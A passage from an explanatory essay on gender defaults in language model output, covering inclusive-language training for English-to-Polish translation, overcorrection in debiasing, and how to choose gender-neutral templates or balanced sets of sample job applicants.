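Translation from English into Polish is closer to the problem of defaults, because Polish often has to specify a person's gender where English leaves it open. The training didn't clearly help there. On a standard measure of overlap with human translations, the original model scored 41.5 and the trained one about 34. Wróblewska and Żuk conclude that training for inclusive language needn't harm translation, but these scores don't support that for translation into Polish. However, the measure penalises correct translations that use different words. Among the Polish translations that a person rated, even those with the least overlap averaged 3.6 out of 5 for inclusive language.

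Paired forms such as "szli i szły" suit groups, but they are clumsy in a letter from one person. A developer who wanted to correct the default in cover letters would need other examples, including neutral letters for applicants whose gender is unknown and consistently feminine ones for women who have stated their gender.

### Overcorrection

A correction can go too far and reverse the bias. Lu and colleagues also combined gender swapping with an older method that removes gender from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. In one program, the average preference went from 2.74 points towards men before any correction to 2.89 points towards women after the strongest combination, and accuracy fell by about three points.

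A less obvious kind of overcorrection gets the average right and leaves the jobs unbalanced. Take the four jobs from the earlier example, with the same invented starting shares, and suppose that a developer multiplies the odds of a woman by 1.86 in each, which brings the average to 50%:

| Job | Women before | Women after | Factor needed for equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 5% | 9% | 19 |
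| Engineer | 20% | 32% | 4 |
| Lawyer | 50% | 65% | 1 |
| Nurse | 90% | 94% | 1/9 |
| Average | 41% | 50% | |

The overall default has disappeared, but almost all carpenters are still men and almost all nurses are still women. The average distance from an even split has risen from 29 to 30 points. Equal shares in every job would require a different correction factor for each one, and the factor for nurses would have to add men rather than women.

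Post-training that favours female characters across the board can't correct a default. The shift towards women in newer English models looks like the result of such training, whether or not developers intended it, because the ranking of jobs by share of women stayed much the same. To correct the default for each job, a developer would have to judge many answers about the same job together and reward a balanced set.

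### One template or two dozen applicants?

The right correction depends on what the text is for. A template for one unknown person should be gender-neutral wherever the language allows it. Using masculine and feminine forms equally often would still give half of the users the wrong form, and matching each occupation's gender ratio would give the wrong form to most male nurses and female mechanics. Where neutral French sounds too stiff, it is better to offer both forms in brackets or ask the user than to guess.

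Neutrality is less useful for a set of sample applicants. A company that wants 24 candidates for an interview exercise probably needs people with names, not placeholders. It can then choose equal numbers of men and women or match their shares in the labour market. If 3% of mechanics are women and a program draws each candidate's gender at that rate, the set will contain no women about 48% of the time (0.97²⁴). That may be acceptable for simulating the workforce, but 12 men and 12 women would be much more useful for training interviewers to treat both alike.

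Anyone requesting a gender-balanced set of application texts should also decide how gender combines with the applicants' other traits. A set with 12 women and 12 men could still make all the women recent graduates and all the men team leaders.
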